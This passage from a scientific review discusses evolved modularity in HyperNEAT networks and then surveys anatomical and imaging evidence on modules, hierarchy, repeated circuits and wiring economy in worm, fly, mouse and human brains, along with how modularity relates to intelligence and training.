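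They had more success when they gave f two sets of outputs, one for each side of the network. Most of these runs reached a perfect score. The networks also evolved a complete separation between left and right, although the researchers had kept all the connections available. Cutting the connections between the sides by hand, without dividing the genome, helped at first but gave no significant advantage by the end.

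Divisions in the genome did not have to line up with divisions in the network. Most runs also reached a perfect score when the researchers cut the network into left and right halves but divided the genome's outputs between the top and bottom of the network. The top-and-bottom division did not help when the network was uncut. Some division of both network and genome seems to have been useful in this task, but it is unclear why mismatched divisions worked.

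The second task used a six-legged robot that had to walk forwards and backwards, turn left and right, jump, and crouch. This time the researchers also selected directly for high Q scores. Networks did worse than with ordinary HyperNEAT when selection favoured a high score in the network alone or in the genome alone, but better when it favoured both. As in the retina task, neither connection cost had a significant effect. The researchers could not combine the two costs because of a technical problem with their selection algorithm, so the costs might have worked together.

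Designing modules by hand did not improve on ordinary HyperNEAT, whether the researchers gave each of the robot's six tasks its own module, its own part of the genome, or both. When the modules were left to evolve, neurons that generated a rhythm often formed one group and neurons with steady activity formed another. A rhythm is useful for several kinds of movement, so this division may suit the robot better than one module per task. The result also suggests that a brain's modules may not correspond to the tasks an observer would list.

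All the robots were still far from mastering the six tasks. The overall score was the product of the six task scores, each of which reached about 1 when evolution optimised that task alone. A robot that scored 0.45 on every task would have an overall score of only about 0.008, which Huizinga and colleagues judged enough to perform all six. But even their best method scored orders of magnitude below what evolution achieved by optimising the tasks separately.

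### Regularity without selection

The experiments so far treat regularity as something that improves performance. It might also be common because random mutations are more likely to produce it, as Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) argue in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*.

They illustrate the argument with monkeys at typewriters. If a typewriter has M keys, the chance that a monkey will type a particular string of 1,000 digits is 1/M^1000. But if a computer runs whatever the monkey types as a program, the monkey can also produce the string by typing instructions for it. An instruction to print "01" 500 times takes only 21 characters, so the chance of typing it is 1/M^21. Most strings have no such short program and remain very unlikely. Genes are also instructions, and a repetitive structure needs fewer instructions. The rest of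 the genome can then vary without altering the structure, so more genomes produce it.

Under fairly general conditions, the probability P that a random genome produces a form p has an upper limit:

P(p) ≤ 2^(−aK(p) − b)

Here K(p) is an estimate of the information needed to describe the form, and a and b are constants for the system. If a = 1, a form that takes ten more bits to describe has a limit about 1,000 times lower. The conditions include having many more possible genomes than possible forms. The formula only sets a maximum, so it does not guarantee that every simple form is common.

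One test used polyominoes, which are shapes built from square tiles. Genomes specified which tile edges would stick together, and evolution favoured shapes made of 16 tiles. There are 13,079,255 such shapes. The 17 most symmetric ones are about a millionth of the total, but they accounted for about 30 per cent of the outcomes. Selection could not have caused this bias towards symmetry, because all the 16-tile shapes were equally fit.

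Johnston and colleagues found similar patterns in biological data. Among protein complexes with six subunits, three simple arrangements account for 76.8 per cent of known examples. RNA molecules 30 letters long have about three million possible folding patterns, but a database of natural RNA contained only 17,603 of them, mostly simple ones. The patterns common among random RNA sequences were a fairly good guide to those common in nature. Johnston and colleagues also randomly varied the 156 parameters of a model of the yeast cell cycle. Simple patterns of activity over time were the most frequent, and the pattern of normal yeast was the simplest and most common.

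They did not test brains. Their supplementary evidence covers other systems, including signalling networks inside cells, and they cite work on the shapes of teeth and leaves. None of this measures how often random mutations would produce regular wiring between nerve cells.

HyperNEAT offers a limited test of whether regular wiring can appear in artificial networks without selection. In the first generation of the four-legged robot experiments, before any selection, some random HyperNEAT genomes already produced coordinated leg movements. Random direct encodings did not appear to do so. If a direct encoding chooses 81 weights independently and at random from ten values, for example, the chance that they will all be equal is 1 in 10^80. An indirect encoding can make them all equal by having f ignore the positions of the neurons. So regular wiring can appear without selection, but how often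 it does depends on the encoding, and real development may differ greatly from HyperNEAT.

Johnston and colleagues caution that when many genes each affect a trait, variation may be spread more evenly in all directions, and the bias towards simple forms may be weak. They expect their argument to apply mainly to the origin of new forms over long periods. It could therefore help to explain how repeated circuits first appeared in nervous systems, but it may explain little about later changes in their size or strength.

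Regularity that arose this way could still be useful, but this explanation weakens the argument that regularity is important because natural selection must have favoured the repeated structure in brains. To decide between the explanations, biologists would need to know what kinds of wiring result from developmental mutations before selection removes the harmful ones.

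## How brains are wired: anatomical evidence

Biologists look for modules, hierarchies and repeated patterns in connectomes, which are maps of the connections in a nervous system. To make the most detailed maps, they slice tissue very thinly, photograph the slices with an electron microscope, and trace each neuron from one slice to the next. The first complete connectome, published in 1986, covered the roughly 300 neurons of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. A complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain followed in 2024. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) analysed its 127,978 neurons and 2.6 million connections, counting a connection only if one neuron made at least five synapses (contacts that pass signals between cells) onto another.

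Researchers have detailed maps of small samples of mammal brains. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, mapped a cubic millimetre of one mouse's cortex, the layered outer sheet of the brain. The sample contains about 500 million synapses. According to *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, the project also recorded how more than 70,000 of the mouse's neurons responded to videos. Researchers can therefore compare neurons' connections with their responses, although a cubic millimetre is too small to show how a whole brain divides into modules.

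Maps of the whole human brain are much coarser, because each unit is a region of tissue containing a vast number of neurons. Researchers make these maps with a form of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) that tracks the movement of water along bundles of nerve fibres. This method detects short connections more easily than long ones.

### Modules in the worm and the fly

In *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*, Emmons (2024) divided a network of 473 cells, mostly neurons and muscles, into ten modules. The division had a modularity score (Q) of 0.517, compared with a maximum of 0.9 for ten equal modules. One module contains the neurons and muscles of the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ. Others contain the muscles for egg laying and defecation. Four run from particular kinds of sensory neurons to motor neurons, which control muscles. Emmons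 suggests that three modules control different kinds of search: moving the nose to examine something right beside it, moving the head towards nearby targets, and moving the whole body towards distant ones.

He warns that the boundaries depend on the algorithm and its settings, and that their exact positions "may be quite arbitrary". For example, AIML and AIMR, a matching left-right pair of neurons, ended up in different modules. An earlier study, *Topological Cluster Analysis Reveals the Systemic Organization of the Caenorhabditis elegans Connectome*, used the worm's left-right symmetry as a guide and found five modules. Some of the difference may come from the data, since earlier maps did not include the muscles.

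The fly's brain is also modular. Ódor, Papp and Deco (2025), in *Fluctuation-dissipation of the Kuramoto model on fruit-fly connectomes*, obtained a Q score of about 0.65 with the Louvain algorithm, which starts with every neuron in its own module and merges modules as long as Q rises. Yadav, Shinde and Singh (2025), in *Brain rewiring during development*, found that larval and adult fly brains were both more modular than random networks whose neurons had the same numbers of connections. They report a larger difference for the adult brain, but this comparison is weak because they used only two random networks for the adult.

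In *Modularity, Hierarchical Flows and Symmetry of the Drosophila Connectome*, Grindrod, Lambiotte and Sahasrabuddhe (2024) imagined a walker moving at random along the connections and looked for the grouping of neurons that gives the shortest description of the walker's route, a method that doesn't rely on Q. If the walker tends to stay in one group for a long time, the description can use the same short names in different groups, just as different towns can each have a High Street. Among 32,272 neurons in the central part of the brain, they found 67 modules, and the 21 most heavily travelled contained 90 per cent of the neurons.

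These modules only partly reflect which neurons are close together. Many extend across much of the brain, and their agreement with a grouping based only on the neurons' positions was 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### How the method changes the answer

Most methods have a setting that controls the size of the modules. In the Q score this is the resolution parameter γ, which multiplies the share of connections expected by chance:

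Q = Σ [L/m − γ(d/2m)²]

The earlier example of two triangles joined by an edge shows the effect of γ. At the usual value of γ = 1, the best division makes each triangle a module. Below γ = 2/7, the best division is a single module containing the whole network, and if γ is high enough, even the triangles break up. The wiring does not determine which value is correct, so researchers often choose one at which repeated runs of the algorithm give similar answers.

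The choice of random network for comparison also matters. The standard one preserves how many connections each unit has but ignores distance. Betzel, Medaglia and colleagues (2017), in *The modular organization of human anatomical brain networks*, point out that a network can have a high modularity score, Q, just because neighbouring units connect. They created six artificial networks with the same density of connections. The one with eight built-in modules had the highest Q. Next came a regular lattice and a network that joined units according to distance alone. Neither had any built-in modules, yet both scored higher than the networks with two or four.

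To allow for distance, they replaced the standard comparison with one in which the chance of a connection falls exponentially as two regions get farther apart:

P = min(1, α e^(−βD))

D is the distance between the regions. The researchers chose α and β so that the comparison network had the observed number of connections and fit the observed wiring as closely as possible. Only connections that distance does not explain raise the new Q, and many of these are long.

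They applied both comparisons to a map of 1,014 regions based on scans of 30 adults. The standard comparison gave four modules of 193 to 280 regions each. The distance-based one gave 82 modules, of which 64 had fewer than ten regions and only 31 were statistically significant. Part of this difference comes from the resolution parameter, which was 1 in the first analysis and 2.6 in the second. With the parameter set to 2.1, the standard comparison gave 18 modules.

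The two divisions also suggest different roles for the same brain regions. In the distance-based division, the regions for touch and movement spread more of their connections across modules, which could mean that they help to integrate the brain's activity. Visual regions are more self-contained in this division. Both divisions come from the same scans, so anyone who infers a region's role from its place in a modular map also has to justify the choice of comparison network.

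Q scores are therefore hard to compare between species. Ódor and colleagues contrast the fly's 0.65 with scores of 0.91 to 0.92 for human connectomes. But the human networks come from imaging, and their units are patches of tissue, while the fly's are mostly single neurons. A network also needs at least 12 modules to score 0.91. The difference is poor evidence that human brains are more modular than fly brains, let alone that modularity explains human intelligence.

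Short wires don't explain all of the fly's local structure. Lin and colleagues built random networks in which nearby neurons were more likely to connect. The fly's brain had more two-way connections and more groups of three mutually connected neurons than these networks. Lin and colleagues did not measure modularity with this comparison.

### Modules within modules

Meunier, Lambiotte and colleagues (2010), in *Hierarchical modularity in human brain functional networks*, looked for nested modules in the brains of 18 people at rest. They used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. They divided each brain into more than 1,800 regions and linked those whose activity rose and fell together. The largest modules corresponded to two visual systems, a central system, and two systems that covered much of the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes.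 These modules contained smaller ones. The visual modules had less internal structure than those in association cortex, which combines information from several senses. Akiki and Abdallah (2019), in *Determining the Hierarchical Architecture of the Human Brain*, later mapped modules at several scales using scans of 1,003 people.

The links in these networks represent correlated activity rather than physical connections. Two regions can be active together because a third drives both, even if no fibre joins them directly. If A correlates strongly with B, and B with C, then A usually correlates with C, so correlations tend to produce clusters. *Hierarchical organization of functional connectivity in the mouse brain* (Bardella, Bifone and colleagues, 2016) compared scans of 41 mice with random data that had the same distribution of correlation strengths, and found that this distribution could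 not explain the nested modules. *Uncovering Intrinsic Modular Organization of Spontaneous Brain Activity in Humans* reports that modules for basic functions such as vision, hearing and movement appeared in every study it compared, but that the overall division into modules differed significantly between studies.

There is also evidence of nesting in physical wiring. In *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks*, Bassett, Greenfield and colleagues (2010) divided each network into modules, tested whether it was more modular than random networks, and then repeated the process inside each module. They found four levels in the worm's nervous system and in a computer chip, three in a human network of 1,000 regions, and two in a human network of 104 regions, which was based on how the volumes of different regions vary together between people. In *Hierarchical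 Modular Structure of the Drosophila Connectome*, Kunin, Guo and colleagues found groups of tens of neurons inside groups of thousands in part of the fly's brain.

The number of levels detected depends on how finely a map divides the brain, since a map of 104 regions cannot show modules smaller than a region. These results support the idea that modules are nested at several scales, but do not establish that worms have a deeper hierarchy than people.

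### The visual hierarchy

The best-known anatomical hierarchy is a series of processing stages in the monkey's visual system. In *Distributed Hierarchical Processing in the Primate Cerebral Cortex* (1991), Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen compiled reports of 305 connections among 32 areas of the macaque's cortex. Most of the cortex has six layers, and Felleman and Van Essen inferred the direction of processing from the layers in which connections start and end. Connections that carry signals away from the eye, such as the one from the first visual area (V1) to the second (V2), end mainly in layer 4. Connections in the opposite direction mostly avoid that layer.

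If a connection from area A to area B ends mainly in layer 4, A goes below B in the hierarchy. Felleman and Van Essen applied such rules to all the connections and arranged the areas in ten levels. They found that about 10 per cent of the pathways and relationships did not fit cleanly, but thought many of these exceptions might come from errors in the data.

The rules determine which of two connected areas is higher but not how much higher, and they don't apply to areas with no known connection between them. For example, if A is below both B and C, then B could be above C, below it, or level with it. *Indeterminate Organization of the Visual System* (Claus Hilgetag, Mark O'Neill and Malcolm Young, 1996) used a computer to search for the orderings that broke the fewest rules, and found more than 150,000 that fitted the data equally well. These orderings share many features, such as the position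 of V1 near the bottom, but the data do not determine a unique sequence of stages.

Later researchers replaced the yes-or-no rules with a measurement. They inject an area with a dye that travels backwards along nerve fibres, and count the cells it reaches in another area. The measure is the share of those cells that lie in the upper layers:

SLN = upper-layer cells / (upper-layer cells + lower-layer cells)

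An SLN near 1 indicates a connection up the hierarchy, and an SLN near 0 a connection down it. If 90 of 100 labelled cells are in the upper layers, SLN is 0.9. Intermediate values are used to estimate how far apart two areas are in the hierarchy. In *Anatomy of Hierarchy* (2014), Nikola Markov, Julien Vezoli and colleagues used SLN to arrange visual areas on a continuous scale. This gives a more precise ordering, but it still depends on the assumption that the layers in which connections begin indicate the direction of processing.

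Insects have no cortical layers of this kind, so researchers have to infer levels from the network itself. Grindrod and colleagues ranked the fly's 21 main modules so that most connections ran upwards and joined modules of similar rank. The ranking ran from modules that mainly send signals to modules that mainly receive them, and the order was clearer than in networks with randomly reversed connections. Pathak, Menon and Sinha (2024) warn in *A hierarchy index for networks in the brain* that levels are hard to identify from a connectome alone. They describe the structure their own index revealed as "complex" and "entangled".

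Other measures can give contradictory results. Ódor and colleagues calculated how unevenly random walkers spread over the fly's neurons and found a rather low level of hierarchy within its modules. They present this as evidence on whether the brain has nested modules or only one layer of them, but their score measures the direction and concentration of flow, not nesting. A large star-shaped network scores close to zero on their measure but gets the highest possible score on Mengistu and colleagues' measure of influence.

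### Shortcuts and parallel routes

Even if visual areas have a rough order, signals can skip some of them. In the macaque, V1 connects to V4 and to the motion area MT both directly and through V2. Felleman and Van Essen themselves described several intertwined streams and found that most pathways run in both directions.

A single network can have both successive stages and parallel routes. *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026), a review of the fly research, describes at least ten parallel channels from the visual system to the fly's internal compass, each carrying signals from a different part of the visual field. It also describes a circuit for motion vision in which signals for opposite directions inhibit one another at three successive levels.

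Emmons found even shorter routes in the worm, where some sensory neurons connect directly to muscles. Each muscle cell in the body wall receives signals from about ten neurons on average, so the muscles themselves combine the signals at the final stage. Most neurons between the sensory neurons and the muscles have about as many inputs as outputs, so they distribute information as much as they gather it. If each stage of processing condensed the results of the one before, these neurons would have many more inputs than outputs.

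The fly's brain also has extensive feedback. Lin and colleagues found that 93.3 per cent of its neurons belong to a single group in which every neuron can reach every other by following connections in the direction signals travel. This would be impossible if connections only ran forward through a series of stages. The shortest route between two neurons in this group averages 4.42 connections. The wiring permits these routes, but signals may usually take other paths or be too weak to travel the whole way.

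### The repeated cortical column

The main claim about regularity in mammalian brains is that the cortex repeats one basic circuit many times. In the 1950s Vernon Mountcastle recorded from the part of the cat's cortex that handles touch. When he moved an electrode straight down through the layers, he tended to find cells that responded to the same kind of stimulus, such as pressure on the skin or movement of a joint, but the kind of stimulus could change abruptly when he moved the electrode sideways. He concluded that the cortex consists of vertical columns, and in 1978 he proposed that similar small columns throughout the cortex perform similar operations on different inputs.

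*The Generalist Brain Module* (Kvalsund and Lepperød, 2025) contrasts Mountcastle's column with the specialised modules that many psychologists had in mind. It describes the column as a general-purpose unit whose role depends on its connections to the senses and to other columns. If the theory is right, evolution could enlarge the cortex by adding copies of a circuit that already worked, which is the kind of reuse that indirect encodings make easy.

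In *A Canonical Microcircuit for Neocortex*, Rodney Douglas, Kevan Martin and David Whitteridge (1989) suggested that the same basic circuit operates throughout the cortex. They derived this circuit from recordings in the cat's visual cortex. It has two groups of excitatory cells, one in the upper layers and one in the lower layers, and a group of inhibitory cells. The excitatory cells amplify a weak signal from outside the cortex, and the inhibitory cells keep the activity under control.

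In *The Cortical Column* (2005), Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reviewed 50 years of research and concluded that the column may have no function. Much of their argument concerns ocular dominance columns, which are groups of cells in V1 that respond mainly to the same eye. Some species have these columns and others do not. If the columns were essential for some kind of vision, animals without them should be worse at it, but nobody had found a visual ability that requires them. The columns can also vary greatly between members of one species, and even between parts of one animal's visual cortex.

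This is a strong argument that ocular dominance columns are not necessary, though they could still provide a small benefit that tests have missed. It is a weaker argument against the need for a repeated circuit without sharp boundaries. Horton and Adams also note that researchers use "column" for several different structures, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Areas of the cortex also differ more than the idea of an identical circuit suggests. Bassett and colleagues note that earlier theories of brain size assumed a constant number of neurons under each unit of cortical surface, which now seems unrealistic. Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues (2023), in *Transcriptomic cytoarchitecture reveals principles of human neocortex organization*, compared gene activity in cells from eight areas of the human cortex. All eight had the same 24 broad classes of cell, but the proportions of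 excitatory cell classes varied substantially. The primary visual cortex was especially distinctive, with a larger population of excitatory cells in layer 4 and some specialised inhibitory cells. These findings fit the idea of a common plan with local variations better than the idea that every area has the same circuit.

The fly is a clearer example of repeated circuits with a known use. Its optic lobes consist of repeated columns, each of which handles a patch of the visual field about 5 degrees wide. Kyllmann and Keesey explain that this repetition lets researchers sort about 10,000 visual neurons into a few hundred types. The same motion-detecting cells repeat across the visual field, which makes sense because an object can move through any part of it. An artificial network gains the same advantage by using the same weights at every position in an image.

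The fly's brain also has left-right symmetry, a regularity that doesn't depend on columns. Of the 21 main modules that Grindrod and colleagues studied, 15 closely matched their own mirror image, and the other six formed three left-right pairs. The two modules in each pair also had nearly the same pattern of connections to other modules. The researchers found the modules using only the connections, so they did not build this symmetry into the result. At this coarse scale, a description of one side of the brain, with an instruction to mirror it, would cover most of the other side.

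### How economical is the wiring?

Most connections in brains are short. In the fly, over 71 per cent of connections join neurons within 50 microns (a twentieth of a millimetre) of each other, although fewer than 3 per cent of all pairs are that close. A close pair is therefore at least 79 times as likely to be connected as a more distant one. We would expect this if brains are under pressure to limit wiring, like the simulated networks in which a penalty on connections produced modules.

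One way to test for wiring economy is to keep all the connections and check whether moving the neurons would save wire. Christopher Cherniak applied this test to 11 clusters of neurons in the worm in *Component Placement Optimization in the Brain* (1994). Of the 39,916,800 possible orders of the clusters along the body, the actual one needs the least wire.

Marcus Kaiser and Claus Hilgetag (2006) reached a different conclusion in *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections in Neural Systems*. Rearranging individual worm neurons on a computer could reduce the total length of wire by 48 per cent, and rearranging 95 areas of the macaque's cortex could reduce it by 32 per cent. The two worm results are compatible because Cherniak moved whole clusters, while Kaiser and Hilgetag could also separate neurons within a cluster, and an arrangement can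 be the best possible for clusters but wasteful for individual neurons.

Bassett and colleagues instead kept the units in place and changed the connections. In the human network of 1,000 regions, the average connection was about 42 per cent as long as in a randomly rewired network, but about twice as long as in a network rewired to use as little wire as possible.

They argue that the extra wire pays for more complex connections. To measure this, they counted the units n in boxes of various sizes and the connections e that crossed each box's boundary. The two followed a rule that engineers had first found in computer chips:

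e ∝ n^p

If units on a three-dimensional grid connect only to their nearest neighbours, doubling the width of a box multiplies the units inside by eight and the connections crossing its boundary by four, so p = 2/3. In the human network p was about 0.78, so eight times as many units have about five times as many crossing connections. A larger share of the wiring therefore links each part of the brain to the rest than in a simple grid. Chips with a higher p tend to support more complex logic, and Bassett and colleagues suggest that the same may be true of brains, but they did not test this.

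### What long connections may buy

Long connections reduce the number of steps between distant neurons. In a ring of 100 neurons that each connect only to their two neighbours, a signal needs 50 steps to reach the opposite neuron. A direct connection between the two reduces this to one step. When Kaiser and Hilgetag rewired worm and macaque networks with only the shortest possible connections, signals needed significantly more steps to travel between units. Fewer steps could mean less delay and fewer chances for noise to corrupt the signal.

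The fly brain seems to combine local clusters with short routes. If we ignore the direction of connections, the shortest route between two neurons averages 3.91 steps, not much more than the 3.57 expected in a random network of the same size and density. But two neurons that share a partner are over 100 times as likely to be connected to each other as in the random network.

Betzel and colleagues argue that evolution would have eliminated long connections if they brought no benefit to offset the material and energy they use. The argument holds only if mutations could remove these connections without damaging something else, and if the saving would be large enough for selection to act on. Some long connections may be left over from how the brain grows. Others may exist to let two particular cells communicate, as when a neuron in the worm's head controls movement in its tail, rather than to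 shorten routes in general.

Long connections might also join the most connected parts of the brain into a "rich club", whose members connect to one another more than chance would predict. In the fly, Lin and colleagues found a rich club that included about 30 per cent of neurons, while Yadav and colleagues found one in the larva but none in the adult. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off for membership is arbitrary, and Kyllmann and Keesey note that the results change with how many synapses researchers require to count a connection. It is therefore still uncertain how important a rich club is for the fly.

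### How modular wiring affects activity

In *Cell-type-specific modularity in E/I networks shapes dynamical regimes and computational capabilities*, Giannakakis, Buendía and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model to study what modules do to a network's activity. Half of the model's neurons excited others and half inhibited them, and the two effects balanced overall. The researchers moved connections into or out of modules without changing the average number. With two modules, the chances of a connection were

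- within a module: (p/2)(1 + r)
- between modules: (p/2)(1 − r)

where p sets the overall density and r runs from 0 for no modules to 1 for complete separation. At r = 0.8, for example, a connection is nine times as likely within a module as between modules. They could set r separately for excitatory and inhibitory neurons.

When excitation was much more modular than inhibition, extra activity in one module produced more excitation than inhibition within that module, even though the network as a whole remained balanced. With strong enough connections, the network could then settle into either of two stable states. Without this difference in modularity, strong connections led to chaotic activity.

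The researchers then trained the network's output, but not its internal connections, to predict chaotic sequences of numbers. Performance improved near the boundaries between types of activity. The arrangements that predicted well included strongly modular excitation with fairly uniform inhibition, which the researchers say resembles the cortex. So modules can change what a network computes, as well as how much wire it uses. But the network could also reach the edge of chaos if the strength of its connections changed, so the result does not show that good prediction requires modules.

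### Why a wiring diagram does not reveal function

The worm's nervous system has about 300 cells, and its map includes every visible synapse. Yet nearly 40 years after the first map, Emmons reports that the functions of 26 of the worm's 46 classes of interneuron (neurons that link other neurons) are still largely unknown.

Kyllmann and Keesey explain why a wiring map alone is not enough to predict how a circuit will behave. The number of synapses is only a rough guide to the strength of a connection, and structure does not directly show whether a connection excites or inhibits. Many maps also leave out electrical contacts between cells. The same circuit can behave differently when chemical signals change its state, and learning can alter synapses after researchers have mapped them.

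A wiring map can still suggest what a circuit does. In the fly's optic lobe, researchers divided the Dm3 neurons into three types by their connections, each aligned with a different axis of the eye's hexagonal grid. From this wiring they predicted that the cells help the fly recognise shapes, and recordings from living flies later confirmed the prediction. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) combined the wiring map with recordings and found that neurons with similar responses tend to connect, even when they are in different visual areas. Both findings depended on measurements of activity as well as anatomy. To find out whether the worm's modules control three kinds of search, researchers would also have to go beyond anatomy, by silencing one module at a time and seeing which kind of search fails.

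## Brain organisation and behaviour: imaging, recording and injury

If modularity and hierarchy help brains to think, we might expect people with more modular or hierarchical brains to think better. Researchers can look for this by comparing people, but they cannot rearrange a healthy person's brain to see what changes. Brain injuries come closer to an experiment because they disable particular parts. Recordings from individual neurons can show how finely a brain separates its functions.

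### Modularity and intelligence

In *Intelligence is associated with the modular structure of intrinsic brain networks* (2017), Hilger, Ekman and colleagues compared brain scans of 309 adults with their IQs, which ranged from 67 to 135. The participants rested in a scanner for about five minutes. The researchers linked small patches of the brain whose activity rose and fell together, then calculated each person's Q score.

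The correlation between Q and IQ was 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The number and size of a person's modules did not predict IQ either. With 309 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.14, so these data make a strong relationship unlikely. However, a five-minute scan gives a noisy estimate of Q, which would make any real correlation look smaller.

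Hilger and colleagues did find associations in particular regions. They measured how widely a region spreads its links with the participation coefficient,

P = 1 − Σ (k_m/k)²,

where k is the region's total number of links and k_m is the number that go to module m. A region with all 12 of its links in one module scores 0, and a region with four links in each of three modules scores 0.67. In people with higher IQs, the anterior insula, a region folded deep inside the brain, spread its links more widely. Part of the frontal lobe and the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes kept more of their links within their own modules. Such opposite effects could cancel out in a score for the whole brain.

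Hilger and colleagues suggest that some regions help intelligence by combining information, and others by working without interference. This is plausible, but searching thousands of patches of brain can also produce patterns that do not recur in other people. Metzen, Stammen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory*, looked for consistent patterns in four data sets with more than 2,000 people in total. They measured how easily each region could reach the others, and how often a region's partners were linked to each other. No region's ease of reaching the others was consistently associated with intelligence in all four data sets.

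Average clustering across the whole brain correlated weakly with intelligence, at about 0.1, in two of the data sets. In one of these, the correlation was 0.07 in the first scan and 0.03 when the researchers scanned the same people again that day. Metzen and colleagues did not test Q or the participation coefficient, so this was not a direct attempt to replicate the 2017 study. But a later paper, *Temporal stability of functional brain modules associated with human intelligence*, again found no relationship between intelligence and overall modularity.

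### Simple and complex tasks

Modularity might help with some tasks and hinder others. Yue, Martin and colleagues (2017), in *Brain Modularity Mediates the Relation between Task Complexity and Performance*, tested a theory that more modular networks do better when time is short, and less modular ones when there is time to combine information from several modules. They predicted that people with more modular brains would do better on simple tasks and worse on complex ones.

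In one study, researchers scanned 52 students, 40 of whom completed all the tasks. The simple tasks were pressing a button when a red square became a green circle, and using a cue to find an arrow faster. The complex tasks included remembering letters while solving arithmetic problems, and switching between sorting objects by colour and by shape. Modularity correlated positively with scores on the simple tasks (0.41) and negatively with scores on the complex tasks (−0.29), although the negative correlation narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference between the two correlations was significant.

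The researchers repeated the analysis with other ways of dividing the brain into regions:

| Map of brain regions | Correlation with simple tasks | Correlation with complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Brodmann, 84 regions | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Eickhoff-Zilles, 90 regions | 0.19 | −0.31 |
| Craddock, 100 regions | 0.15 | −0.22 |
| Glasser, 360 regions | 0.15 | −0.26 |
| Power, 256 regions | −0.06 | −0.25 |

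Only the correlation of 0.41 is significant. The negative correlations are more consistent, but all five rows come from the same 40 people, so they are not five separate confirmations. The simple score combined only two tasks, one of which measured ability unreliably. In *Corrigendum*, Ramos-Nuñez, Fischer-Baum and colleagues (2018) report similar results from a companion study, with a significant positive correlation for simple tasks and a non-significant −0.26 for complex ones. The same six researchers wrote both papers, so the theory still needs an independent test with many more people.

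### Larger samples and smaller effects

Many studies of ageing use a measure called system segregation instead of Q. It is (W − B)/W, where W is the average strength of links within the brain's systems and B is the average strength of links between them. If W is 0.4 and B is 0.1, segregation is 0.75. System segregation usually declines as adults age.

*Age-related differences in functional brain network segregation* reports correlations of 0.40 to 0.53 between segregation and memory or reasoning scores in a few dozen people. *Neuropathology determines whether brain systems segregation benefits cognitive performance* (2025) tested 6,455 people aged 30 to 95, and most of its effects were between 0.01 and 0.06. Greater segregation among the systems that combine information was associated with better memory, but the effect was 0.020 after the researchers adjusted for age and other factors. On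 an IQ-like scale with a standard deviation of 15 points, someone one standard deviation higher in segregation would score only 0.3 points higher on memory, on average. Among people aged 46 to 55, lower segregation was associated with better scores for accumulated knowledge.

Small studies tend to exaggerate effects because only large correlations reach significance. With 45 people, a correlation has to be about 0.29 or more to be significant, so it will look substantial even if the true relationship is weak. The two studies also tested different people in different ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to sample size.

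The relationship between segregation and cognition may also change with age. Calder, Helmick and Hashmi (2026), in *High brain network system segregation is differentially linked with cognitive performance*, studied 179 younger and 117 older adults. Greater segregation was associated with better vocabulary and reading in both groups, but with better executive function (the control of attention and action) only in the older group. *Network segregation is associated with processing speed in the cognitively healthy oldest-old* found a positive relationship between segregation and overall cognition among healthy people over 85. High segregation in old age may protect thinking, or it may indicate that a brain has aged well in other ways.

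Scans can create misleading differences between people. *Measures of resting-state brain network segregation and integration* found that measured segregation varies with the amount of data from each person. People who move more in the scanner usually provide less usable data, and in one of Metzen and colleagues' data sets, they also had lower intelligence scores. A study that doesn't account for movement could therefore find a link between segregation and intelligence that has nothing to do with how the brain works.

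### Modularity during a task

A brain's modularity also changes from moment to moment. Finc, Bonna and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic reconfiguration of functional brain networks during working memory training*, scanned people as they watched a moving square and listened to spoken letters. In the easier version, participants indicated when the position or letter matched the previous one. In the harder version, they compared each with the one two steps earlier. Modularity was highest at rest, lower during the easy version and lowest during the hard one.

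*Influence of goals on modular brain network organization during working memory* reports that people with less modular activity during the relevant parts of a memory task performed better. This supports the idea that hard tasks require cooperation between modules. A brain might still benefit from separating its systems at rest and linking them when necessary, so the finding doesn't mean that a permanently less modular brain would be better.

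*The dynamics of functional brain network segregation in feedback-driven learning* found that the brain as a whole became more segregated as people learned from feedback, but the frontoparietal network, which helps to control behaviour, became less segregated. A single modularity score would not show this difference.

### Predicting who will benefit from training

Some studies measure modularity before people start training and then see who improves. Gallen, Baniqued and colleagues (2016), in *Modular Brain Network Organization Predicts Response to Cognitive Training in Older Adults*, studied 15 older adults who spent 12 weeks practising how to extract the main ideas from complex information. Those with more modular brains at the start improved more on a test of this skill, with a correlation of 0.65. The correlation was only 0.03 for another test, in which participants said what two things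 have in common. Among 14 people waiting for training, modularity did not predict improvement on either test.

Low starting scores predicted improvement on the main test even better, with a correlation of −0.80. The correlation was −0.83 in the waiting group, so training can't be the whole explanation. Someone who scores unusually badly once will probably do better the next time, because the low score was partly bad luck. When the researchers adjusted for starting scores, the correlation between modularity and improvement fell to 0.57 but remained significant.

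Exercise programmes have given similar results. *Brain Network Modularity Predicts Exercise-Related Executive Function Gains in Older Adults* found that modularity predicted gains in two of the three exercise groups that had improved in fitness and executive function. In *Brain Network Modularity Predicts Improvements in Cognitive and Scholastic Performance in Children*, modularity predicted improvement among children in a physical activity programme but not among those on a waiting list. The finding has recurred across age groups and kinds of training, so it is less likely to be a fluke of one small sample.

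These studies do not show that modularity causes people to learn more. Gallen and colleagues randomly assigned people to training or a waiting list, so their study can help estimate the effect of training, but they did not randomise modularity. The more modular participants might also have had healthier blood vessels, slept better before the scan or kept still more easily, and some of these differences could affect learning. Modularity could help doctors predict who will benefit from a programme without causing the benefit.

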